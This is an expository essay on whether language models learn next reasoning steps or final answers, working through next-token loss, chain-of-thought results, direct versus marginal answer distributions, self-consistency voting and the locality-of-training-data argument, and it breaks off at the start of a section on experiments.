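# Do language models predict the next reasoning step or the final answer?

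## Next-token prediction and the claim about reasoning steps

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question or half a calculation, the network assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. A short program picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this loop to produce everything the model writes. Papers from 2021 and 2022 showed that such models solve many more problems when they write out intermediate steps before answering. A common explanation is that the network learns how to take the next step of a computation, rather than learning the distribution of final answers directly, because developers train it to predict what comes next. This explanation combines several claims, some with much stronger evidence than others.

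### The generation loop

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and sometimes single digits or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. In one run of the network, called a forward pass, the sequence of tokens so far passes through a fixed number of layers, and the network outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A program then either samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, or always takes the most probable one. It adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end.

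Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop in one line:

S₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here S₀ is the user's input, M is the model together with the choice of a token, and ⊕ means "append". Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets the person can read the board and add one word, and only the board's contents carry over. The board corresponds to a language model's tokens. Real systems cache internal results to save time, but the network could recompute everything in the cache from the tokens. If two ways of solving a problem were equally probable before the model sampled a token, that token is the only record of which one the model took.

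### What pretraining scores

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses existing text. McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, reduces it to two nested loops that go through each position in each text and make the token that came next more likely after the tokens before it.

The mathematics behind this is the chain rule of probability. For a text of n tokens,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

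where ∏ multiplies over all positions i from 1 to n and the bar means "given". The rule is an identity. It holds for any distribution over texts, so a model that only ever supplies next-token probabilities still defines a probability for every whole text. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the same factors:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers L. A token to which the network gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.6, so tokens the network considered unlikely add much more. Suppose a text has three tokens and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The penalties add up to about 1.7. The probability of the whole text is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, and its negative logarithm is also about 1.7. Scoring a text token by token therefore gives the same result as scoring it whole.

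The next-token loss does not measure whether a statement is correct. If a training text contains a wrong sum, the model is trained to predict the wrong digit. The loss also gives the tokens in the answer to a question the same weight as any others, including commas. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), an essay for the online magazine The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper tested a version of GPT-2, an old and weak model, that had only been pretrained. She typed "who was the president in 1880", and it continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and more invented history. In ordinary text, a fragment like hers probably begins a clause about some person more often than it precedes a name, and the model continued it accordingly.

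The loss is computed one token at a time, but the correct probability of each token depends on everything that could follow. Of the total probability of all complete texts that could continue the current one, it is the share belonging to texts in which that token comes next. *From zero-shot decoding to grand-canonical reasoning* (2026) describes each token's score as an immediate score plus a correction for all the futures the token makes possible, and concludes that next-token prediction already looks ahead in precisely this sense. If 70% of the solutions to a problem begin with a subtraction, then "subtract" should get a probability of 0.7 after the question, which depends on whole solutions. But a network can match that number without working through any of them, since a table of frequencies would be enough to produce it.

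### One problem, answered twice

The opening illustration in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a problem about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt contained an example with only a question and its answer, the model answered 27. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained after lunch and that 3 + 6 = 9, and it correctly answered 9. The intermediate text is called a chain of thought, or reasoning trace.

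The effect was large for the biggest models of the time and absent or negative for small ones. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best result then on record for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Wei and colleagues also ran two controls on another Google model, LaMDA 137B. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for, and in the other it gave its reasoning after the answer. In both, the model did about as well as when it answered directly. So for that model at least, the improvement came from the content of the steps and from writing them before the answer. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar improvement without worked examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step".

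A single step in such a trace can take many tokens. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to add numbers such as 29 and 57, with the digits spaced apart so that each was one token. The direct answer, 86, is two tokens. When the model writes out its work, the first step, adding 9 and 7, takes a whole line, which contains the remaining digits (2 and 5), the resulting 6 and the carried 1. The model needs a separate forward pass to generate each token on that line.

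Some of those passes select a step, and others complete a step already selected. In the apple problem, the tokens right after "So they had" determine whether the model deals with the lunch or with the new apples. The 3 after "23 − 20 =" only completes the subtraction. If a model begins to write "23 − 20" because a subtraction belongs at that point, it has already selected more than the next token when it produces the first digit. "Predicts the next step" is therefore a stronger claim than "predicts the next token", and an argument for the weaker claim does not by itself establish the stronger one.

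### Three readings of the claim

The claim that language models learn next steps and not final answers can mean any of these:

- (a) Objective: training scores only the next token.
- (b) Content: what the network learns is a rule for moving from one step to the next, not a map from question to answer.
- (c) Computation: while it writes a step, the network has not worked out the final answer.

For pretraining, the objective reading is close to true by definition, because each term of the loss concerns one token. But it implies less than it seems to, since the terms add up to a score for the whole text. When the network predicts a late token badly, the correction also changes the computations at earlier positions that the prediction used. Reinforcement learning on final answers has a different objective, which rewards a whole generated trace when its answer is correct, so the reading does not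 apply there.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives the most exact recent statement of the content reading. If the next token depends only on the c most recent tokens, those c tokens act as a state, and a reasoning trace is a path through a graph. Each node is a possible c-token context, and each edge is a token that leads from one context to another. A model that has learned the edges can string them together into solutions that never appeared in its training data.

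One task in the study by Nadgir and colleagues is solving equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. In the version with frequent states, the trace gives the current equation after every operation: −4(2x + 13) = −132, then 2x + 13 = 33, then 2x = 20, then x = 10. Someone could continue from the latest equation alone. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on such traces (that is, trained an existing model further). Then, while it was writing a solution, they replaced the operation it was about to choose with a random one. In their printed example, the random operation is "add 5 to both sides". The model wrote down the resulting equation, subtracted the 5 and went on to x = 10. A rule for what to do with the current equation explains the subtraction, which a stored link between this question and the number 10 would not. This example fits the content reading, but Nadgir and colleagues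 do not think that reading always holds. They think that the more earlier text the next token depends on, the closer the model comes to recognising patterns in whole problems.

It is also uncertain whether next-token training teaches rules of this kind at all. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), it mainly teaches a network which tokens occur near each other, and teaches the unchanging rules behind them less well. Part of the reason is that the network is always given the correct earlier tokens during training, so it can learn shortcuts from neighbouring tokens and bypass the reasoning. In the apple problem, a network that has just been given "They bought 6 more apples, so they have 3 +" can get the 6 by copying.

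The computation reading concerns what happens inside the network at a given moment, and neither of the other readings implies it. Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), where a fixed formula produces each number from the earlier ones. One program might add a single number per call, while another works out two and writes down only the second. Both contain the same rule, but the second program does more between entries than its output shows. Similarly, a network that has learned a good rule for steps could apply it several times within a forward pass, as far as its layers allow, and reach the answer to a short problem before writing any of the working. A network might also imitate the look of solutions it has seen, without any general rule, and hold no information about the answer until the last line.

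### Who has held these views

The early papers made a weaker claim than the one that grew out of them. Nye and colleagues were concerned that a model answering directly must solve the whole problem in one forward pass, which does a fixed amount of computation however hard the problem is. They therefore had the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". After fine-tuning, this raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. But when they trained on only 374 programming tasks and asked for the output of human-written Python code, the direct method got 10% right and the scratchpad 5%. Wei and colleagues wrote that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached its answer, but they called the full computation behind an answer an open question.

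The broadest form of the content reading comes from "Simulators", a 2022 essay published under the name Janus. It treats the text so far as the state of a small world and the model as the rule that produces the next state, much as physical laws determine how planets move. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarizes this as the model simulating how texts play out according to the rules and genres of language. It retells the story of a user who got a poor answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The first prompt had called for a continuation of a text about the question, which need not contain a good answer. This view fits the claim about reasoning steps well, but each transition is a single token, and the view doesn't explain how the network arrives at it.

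Several essays from 2026 object to the phrase "just a next-token predictor". Piper points out that the models people use have had much more training since pretraining, and she credits that later training with almost all of their intelligent behaviour. This seems too strong, given that PaLM 540B had only been pretrained when it worked through word problems from eight examples. McGoldrick argues that the phrase describes the form of the mechanism, not what it encodes. For example, a program that guesses a grandmaster's next chess move and a program that picks the move most likely to win both output one move at a time.

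Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the fullest version of the reply. It argues that calling an AI a "next-token predictor" confuses levels. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum thinks about the sum. Similarly, next-token prediction shaped the network, but the network may work by quite different means. As evidence, Alexander cites a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The network represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on helix-like curves in six dimensions and compares them by rotating the curves, a method that would be hard to guess from the loss function.

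The reply works against anyone who infers the computation reading from the objective reading, but it does not show that the computation reading is false. The line-break machinery, though strange, still serves to predict only the next token. Researchers have to measure whether a network already has the final answer while it is still writing steps. *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports one attempt using probes, which are small models trained to read a given piece of information from a network's internal states. On tasks that chain several operations, the probes could reliably recover the exact answer only one or two steps before the end of the reasoning. On easier problems, a rough signal of the answer was present near the start.

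## Three distributions over the final answer

The phrase "the distribution of final answers" can mean three things, and a model can have one of these distributions without having computed another. In the formulas below, x is a question, z is a reasoning trace and y is a final answer.

The direct answer distribution describes a model that must answer at once. The prompt ends with something like "Answer:", and the next tokens are the answer itself:

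p_direct(y | x) = p(y | x, no trace)

The marginal answer distribution describes a model that reasons freely first. Many traces can lead to the same answer, so the answer's probability is a sum over all of them:

P(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The formula weights each trace by how likely the model is to write it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a training method on this formula in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* and point out that P(y | x) is not the probability of giving y without thinking.

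The prefix answer distribution is the same sum taken partway through a trace. After k tokens, as Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define it,

P_k(y) = Σ_r p(r | x, z₁ … z_k) p(y | x, z₁ … z_k, r)

where r runs over every way the rest of the trace could go. Before the trace begins, this is the marginal distribution. Once the trace is complete there is nothing left to sum over, and only p(y | x, z) remains.

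### A worked example

Suppose a puzzle turns on an unknown B, which is either 0 or 1, and the model always begins by settling B. It writes B = 1 with probability 0.7 and B = 0 with probability 0.3. After B = 1 it answers 12 with probability 0.9, and after B = 0 with probability 0.2. Otherwise it answers 18. The marginal probability of 12 is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

None of these numbers determines the direct distribution. It could, for instance, be 0.4 for 12:

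| Situation | Distribution | Probability of 12 | Probability of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must answer at once | Direct | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The model is about to reason | Marginal | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| The model has written B = 1 | Prefix | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The model has written B = 0 | Prefix | 0.20 | 0.80 |

This model would usually say 18 if it had to answer immediately, and 12 if it could reason first.

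A model that has learned only how to take the next step still has a distribution over final answers, because its step probabilities imply one. The forward pass that picks the value of B outputs probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a later pass outputs 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the model wrote. If the model works through the puzzle 1,000 times, about 690 of its answers will be 12, but the number 0.69 need not appear anywhere inside the network. In the same way, the rules of snakes and ladders fix the first player's chance of winning, whether or not the players know it.

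Weighted by how often each case occurs, the two prefix values again average to 0.69. At any point in any trace, the prefix distribution equals its average over everything the model might write next. Forced answer completion, in which a researcher cuts a trace short and makes the model answer immediately, need not behave this way. In the example, the forced-answer probability of 12 would start at 0.4 and end at 0.69, averaged over many traces. Forced-answer probabilities can therefore rise steadily even when the prefix distribution does not change on average. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the model finish its reasoning many times from the same prefix and counting the answers. The later discussion of when an answer settles covers their results.

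### Why the direct answer can differ

Prompts for an immediate answer and prompts for a worked solution are different contexts, and a network learns what follows each from different texts. Bare answers appear in answer keys, quiz lists and hasty forum replies, while worked solutions appear in textbooks and tutorials, whose writers often took more care.

The pretraining loss does not push the two probabilities of 12 to agree. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the loss as a sum with a separate term for each token of each document. A forum reply of "12" contributes a term for 12 right after the question. A worked solution contributes terms for "B", "=", "1" and the rest of the reasoning before its term for 12. No term contains both probabilities, so the loss does not penalize a network for giving 0.4 in one format and implying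 0.69 in the other. The two formats share the network's weights, and learning one may well improve the other, although the loss does not require it.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, not propositions, and that these probabilities reflect how likely a token is to appear in a text rather than the strength of a belief. It adds that the training text is itself incoherent. On this view, a direct probability of 0.4 for 12 estimates how often 12 follows in texts like this one.

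### What an ideal predictor would do

A gap like the one between 0.4 and 0.69 can exist even without a limit on computation, though it may also be true that the network cannot do the whole calculation in one forward pass. An ideal predictor, for example, could show a gap even though it has unlimited computing power and gives every token its exact probability under the training distribution. A comment on the post *GPTs are predictors not imitators* quotes Janus's "Simulators", which describes the objective of this kind of training as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference". The ideal predictor reaches that objective.

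Suppose 1,000 texts in the training data discuss the puzzle. In 200 of them the writer shows the working, and 138 of these (69%) arrive at 12. The other 800 give a bare answer, which is 12 in 320 cases (40%). After "Answer:", the ideal predictor gives 12 a probability of 0.4. When it starts on a worked solution, its marginal probability for 12 is 0.69. If the question leaves the format open, the probability that the text ends in 12 is

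0.2 × 0.69 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.458

so the predictor obeys the laws of probability exactly, and the gap remains. More computing power would not close it, because the two numbers are correct answers to different questions.

Suppose someone deletes the working from a random half of the worked solutions to many such puzzles. The shortened texts end in 12 as often as the complete ones, so an ideal predictor would have to give 12 a probability of 0.69 straight away, even for a puzzle that was not in its training data. If a network trained on these texts still gave 0.4 for a new puzzle, it would be failing to compute the sum, either because it has too few layers or because it has not learned how.

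With real training data, the two effects are mixed in proportions that depend on the question. Printed solutions to 7,483 × 9,216 nearly always end in 68,963,328, whether or not they show the working, so a poor direct answer mostly reflects what the network can compute in one forward pass. On a question that people often answer carelessly, much of the accuracy gap between answering directly and reasoning first could come from careless answers in the training texts. The size of the gap therefore doesn't isolate what a forward pass can do.

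### Making the two agree

Developers could also train a network to make its direct answers match an average over explanations. One such proposal is Scientist AI, a system designed to estimate probabilities rather than pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines its target as the average of the predictions of all possible theories, each weighted by its probability given the data. Nobody can list all the theories, so the plan is to train a network to output the average directly. A later version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), adds a second network that suggests a few relevant unknowns. The predictor can then improve its first estimate by averaging over sampled values of those unknowns.

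Current language models have no such training, but some give fairly consistent probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records from which to infer an unstated fact, such as a news source's track record, which suggests whether the source is careful or careless. In separate calls, he asked for the probability of an event X, the probability of each possible state of the hidden fact, and the probability of X given each state. Combining the last two as in the worked example gives a second estimate of the probability of X to compare with the first. The mean differences were 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro) had substantial inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

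On simple artificial items that stated every probability and required only calculation, all seven models were nearly consistent. Two answers close to the truth must be close to each other, so accurate models can become consistent with no pressure to agree. Outside those simple items, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were sometimes inconsistent even when the records stated every probability. Within every model, items with larger inconsistencies also had larger errors. The models reasoned before giving each of these probabilities, using an average of about 400 tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol and 16,900 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Potash's results therefore concern agreement between reasoned answers to related questions and don't directly measure the gap between answering at once and reasoning first.

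### Estimating the marginal by sampling

Nobody can compute the marginal distribution of a real model exactly, because there are too many possible traces. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ traces of just 100 tokens. But sampling from the marginal is easy. Each time the model writes a trace and then an answer, that answer is one draw, and the share of draws equal to 12 estimates P(12 | x).

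Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a way of answering questions. Until then, researchers had usually generated a single trace by taking the most probable token each time. This can produce a wrong answer even when the marginal distribution favours the right one. Suppose a model has three ways to open a solution, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first leads to 18, and the other two lead to 12, the right answer. Taking the most probable opening gives 18, although 12 has a marginal probability of 0.6.

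Wang and colleagues sampled 40 traces, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common answer:

ŷ = argmax_a Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if trace i ended in answer a and 0 otherwise. They described the procedure as "sample-and-marginalize", and it is now generally known as self-consistency or majority voting. With PaLM 540B, it raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. On AQuA, another set of math problems, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 48.3%. The much smaller UL2-20B only went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. None of this required any further training, so PaLM's step probabilities already implied a better set of answers than one greedy trace revealed.

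Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that trace and answer, which lowered the GSM8K score to 59.9%. The score probably fell because this weighting counts a trace's probability twice, since probable traces already turn up more often in the sample. On average, the weighted vote for an answer is proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities of its traces, which favours an answer with one very likely trace over one with many moderately likely traces. When they adjusted the weights for length, the weights became nearly equal and the score returned to 74.1%.

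Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the expected squared error of a vote share into two parts. If p is the marginal probability of an answer and n is the number of traces, then

error = p(1 − p)/n + (p − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The first part is sampling error. With p = 0.69, an estimate typically misses by about 0.15 with 10 traces and 0.07 with 40, and halving the miss takes four times as many traces. The second part is the model's own error. If 12 is correct, this part is (0.69 − 1)², or about 0.10, however many traces one samples. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) reports the matching experimental pattern: as the sample grows, the winning answer settles on the top answer of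 the model's own distribution, and accuracy rises to the level of that distribution.

To reduce the sampling error, Zhou, Tan and colleagues add up the model's probabilities for the sampled traces, counting repeated traces once, and drop answers with very little support. On four sets of math problems, this matched majority voting with at most half as many traces. In their theory, the error shrinks like (1 − p/k)ⁿ, where k is the number of traces that lead to the answer. For long traces, k is enormous and 1 − p/k is almost 1, so the formula alone doesn't show that the error shrinks quickly.

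The success of a vote also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the example of a vote among nine responses drawn at random from eight correct and 12 wrong ones. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the wrong responses all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers. In both cases, a single response is right 40% of the time.

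Reasoning changes this part of the distribution too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, changing nothing else, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. For the 8B model on the competition problems in MATH-500, the figure was 38% with thinking off and 51% with it on. It rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. The models were also wrong much less often with thinking on, and the two effects on voting roughly cancelled out. The comparison only approximates direct versus marginal, because a model can still show some working in its visible reply with thinking off. But it shows that reasoning changes the relative odds of the wrong answers as well as moving probability to the right one.

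### Training on the marginal

Majority voting leaves the network as it is. Zhou, Liu and colleagues instead train a model to increase the marginal probability of a correct answer. They treat the trace as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that affects the outcome but that the training target does not specify. The target is log P(y | x) for a correct y, which again involves a sum over all traces. Their solution is a second model q, which sees the correct answer as a hint and writes traces that are likely to lead to it. For any q, a standard inequality gives

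log P(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term on the right is high when the answer is probable given traces sampled from q. The second term measures the difference between two distributions and penalizes traces that the reasoning model itself would be unlikely to generate.

The puzzle shows why the hint helps. If 12 is correct, the left side is log 0.69, or −0.37. If q ignores the hint and gives B = 1 its usual probability of 0.7, the right side is −0.56. The two sides are equal if q conditions on the hint and gives B = 1 a probability of 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. This is how often B = 1 occurs among traces that end in 12. Raising the right side then means raising the marginal itself. Using several traces at once also narrows the gap between the two sides.

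In practice, q can copy the answer into the trace instead of reasoning toward it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues therefore train q on traces from the reasoning model, weighted by how often each leads to a correct answer. They have q write eight solutions to each training question and score them by accuracy and by how natural they are for the reasoning model. They then train a new reasoning model on the best-scoring solutions together with the original ones.

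With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 55.7% on five math benchmarks, compared with 51.4% after ordinary training on the original solutions. Without the answer hint, the average fell to 48.2%. A 32B model improved less over ordinary training, from 70.3% to 72.0%. The resulting models still write one token at a time, but the probability of a final answer, summed over traces, guided their training. The same framework covers reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, where the expected reward equals the marginal probability of a correct answer.

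*Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses a related method in which the model reasons in a short sequence of newly added tokens that have no prior meaning. The ideal objective is again a sum over traces that can't be computed, so training alternates between proposing a trace and updating the model on it.

### Sharpening answers instead of transcripts

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, return to using models without further training. Earlier methods, called power sampling, raise the probability of each complete output to a power and rescale, so that likely outputs become more likely. Arzhantsev and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target because it makes different solutions with the same answer compete for probability.

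Suppose a model can reach 12 by seven solutions with a probability of 0.1 each, and 18 by one solution with a probability of 0.3. Squaring the probability of each whole output gives 12 a total weight of 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 and 18 a weight of 0.3² = 0.09, so 18 ranks first. The weighted vote that lowered PaLM's score on GSM8K has the same flaw. Squaring the marginal probability of each answer instead gives 12 a weight of 0.7² = 0.49 and 18 a weight of 0.3² = 0.09, so 12 ranks first. As the power increases, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1. Majority voting with a large sample approximates this limit.

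The marginal is unknown, but its K-th power has a convenient form:

P(y | x)ᴷ = E[p(y | x, z₁) × … × p(y | x, z_K)]

where E is the average over K traces sampled independently. In the puzzle with K = 2, both traces write B = 1 with probability 0.49, one writes each value with probability 0.42, and both write B = 0 with probability 0.09. The average is 0.49 × 0.81 + 0.42 × 0.18 + 0.09 × 0.04 = 0.4761, which is 0.69². The algorithm based on this identity samples several traces and then writes one shared answer. For each token of the answer, it multiplies the probabilities that the token has after the different traces, so a token needs support from all of them. It ignores how a token affects the rest of the answer, which makes it an approximation.

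The results for Qwen3-8B, with 32 traces for voting and for sharpening, depend on the kind of answer:

| Method | MATH-500 (math) | HumanEval+ (code) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled trace | 84.5% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Majority vote | 93.2% | 85.4% | 30.9% |
| Marginal sharpening | 92.4% | 87.8% | 34.3% |

Voting was slightly better on math, where software can recognise that two expressions are equal. On code, two programs that do the same thing rarely match character for character, so their votes split. Sharpening also ran much faster than power sampling. With Qwen3-4B and a limit of 8,192 tokens, a HumanEval+ problem took 3 minutes instead of 115. Some of the benefit of using many traces probably comes from the length limit, because a larger sample is more likely to contain traces that finish within it. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-4B got 29% of the MATH-500 problems right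 with one trace and 54% with voting.

### Questions on which people disagree

The ideal answer distribution for a math problem puts all the probability on one answer, but on questions where people disagree, a good predictor should reproduce the split. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged each item. In two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they choose the better of two explanations. Chen and colleagues recorded the models' probabilities for the options before any reasoning and again after a complete reasoning trace.

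Reasoning improved top-choice accuracy for all seven models on SNLI and on the explanation task, but lowered it for five of the seven on MNLI. The models' overall distributions moved closer to the human ones in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and task, including several in which accuracy fell.

To find out where these effects came from, Chen and colleagues gave every model the traces written by every other model. The top choice depended almost entirely on the trace. On MNLI, all seven models scored 60.9% after reading traces by Olmo, and between 68.5% and 69.4% after reading those by R1-Llama. The trace accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy across combinations of reader and writer. But the reading model accounted for 83% of the variation in distance from the human distribution, and for 71% of the variation in how closely the ranking of the options matched the human one. Chen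 and colleagues conclude that the trace determines the final choice, while the model's prior tendencies determine how it spreads probability over the alternatives.

These percentages show that two models given the same trace tend to have the same top choice but rank the rest differently. They divide up the differences between seven models and seven sets of traces, and some of those differences are small. They don't imply that reasoning left the distributions unchanged, since most of them moved towards the human ones.

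The probabilities in this experiment are p(y | x, z), the model's distribution after one particular trace, rather than the marginal distribution. Chen and colleagues note that a trace often ends by stating its conclusion. In the puzzle, a trace that ends with "so the answer is 12" would push the probability of 12 close to 1, and the 0.69 would be visible only across many traces. A model could in principle match a 69-to-31 split among people by reaching one conclusion in 69% of its traces and the other in 31%, even if it looked certain at the end of each. Testing this would require sampling many traces for each item and comparing how often they reach each conclusion with the human votes.

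## The argument from training data

A model's direct and reasoned answers can differ because bare answers and worked solutions come from different kinds of text. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) describes another property of training data, which would matter even if every writer were equally careful. Most texts deal with a few closely related things, so the training data contains many examples of close relations and few of distant ones. A model can work out a distant relation by writing down the intermediate steps.

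Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page about France names the capital but usually doesn't describe its climate, which is covered on the page about Paris. A model trained on such pages might answer correctly right away, but it is more likely to do so if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because its training data includes texts that mention Paris and then describe its climate.

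### The premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Each text covers a small neighbourhood of related things, and the neighbourhoods overlap. Paris appears on both pages.
2. The things that appear together are the ones that affect each other most directly.
3. A model learns the relation between two things well if they often appear together, and badly if they don't.
4. A distant relation runs through the things in between. For someone who knows that the city is Paris, "France" adds nothing about its climate.

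If all four premises hold, a model will be good at single steps but poor at jumping straight to an answer many steps away, and writing out the steps will make up much of the difference. This supports the content reading, that networks learn steps rather than a map from questions to answers. But none of the premises is about next-token prediction, so if the argument is right, the same network with the same loss should learn to give distant answers directly when its training texts contain them.

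The fourth premise has a mathematical form. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_b P(C | B = b) P(B = b | A)

which is the same kind of sum as the marginal answer distribution, with B in place of the reasoning trace.

### A chain of three variables

Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1. A takes either value equally often, B copies A with probability 0.9, and C copies B with probability 0.9. Some training texts show A with B and others show B with C, but none shows A with C. If A is 1, C can be 1 because both links copied correctly or because both failed:

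P(C = 1 | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A model that has never seen A with C, and has to give a probability immediately, falls back to 0.5.

The model's knowledge of the single links will also be imperfect. Suppose each learned link is 90% truth and 10% uniform noise. The model then gives B the same value as A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and likewise for C and B. Chaining the two links gives C the same value as A with probability 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.76. This is 0.06 below the true value, while the direct estimate is 0.32 below it.

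The 0.76 is an average over traces, and a single trace gives a much less reliable estimate. The model's probability for C = 1 is 0.86 if it writes B = 1 and 0.14 if it writes B = 0. The expected squared error is about 0.066 with one trace and 0.010 with the average of ten, compared with 0.102 for the direct estimate.

The model gives 0.5 even though it has enough information to do better. A and B differ in 10% of cases, and so do B and C, so A and C can differ in at most 20%. The pairs alone therefore limit P(C = 1 | A = 1) to between 0.8 and 1, and the fourth premise narrows it to exactly 0.82. A model that gives 0.5 has not combined these facts, and writing steps can help it do so without adding new data.

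### The theorem

Prystawski and colleagues prove a general version for a chain of variables Y₁, …, Y_N, each of which depends only on the one before it and takes values in a finite set X. Every training sample contains two neighbouring variables and nothing else, and all neighbouring pairs are equally common. The model q is whatever distribution minimizes

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

where H is cross-entropy, the average of −log q over data from the first distribution. The first term is the ordinary loss on the training data p. The second is the same loss on sequences drawn uniformly at random, as if someone had mixed random sequences into the training set. The theorem says that for any two variables that are not neighbours, sampling the variables in between gives an estimate with less bias than direct prediction. Bias here is the distance between the true probability and the model's average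 estimate.

The proof first works out what q looks like. For neighbouring variables both terms of R apply, and the best compromise is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one, like the 90/10 mixture above. For variables that are not neighbours, the training data contain no examples, so only the random sequences matter, and q gives every value the probability 1/|X|. The proof then shows that chaining mixtures produces another mixture:

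average chained estimate = λ × truth + (1 − λ) × 1/|X|

λ is the product of the links' weights on the truth, so it lies between 0 and 1. The chained estimate's error is therefore (1 − λ) times the direct error. In the example, λ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the error shrinks from 0.32 to 0.19 × 0.32, or about 0.06.

The appendix adds an assumption that the main statement leaves out. In the table of probabilities from one variable to another, the columns as well as the rows must sum to 1. For yes/no variables, this means a link copies a 0 as reliably as a 1. Without this assumption, noise that is uniform after one link might not be uniform after the next. The result also holds only if the true probability differs from 1/|X|, since otherwise the direct estimate is already exact.

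How much reasoning helps depends on the strength of the links. In a chain of ten links like those above, the true probability that the last variable matches the first is 0.554. The chained estimate of 0.519 is closer than the direct estimate of 0.5, but the direct estimate was already nearly right. This is why Prystawski and colleagues call strong dependencies an important precondition for reasoning to help.

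I would add a fifth premise, which the theorem builds in without argument.

The minimum runs over all possible distributions, so q can set P(C | A) independently of P(B | A) and P(C | B), like separate cells in a table. But a neural network uses the same weights to produce all three probabilities, and it could in principle go from A to B to C within one forward pass. The argument works only to the extent that networks fail to do this, which has to be determined by experiment.

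### The experiment

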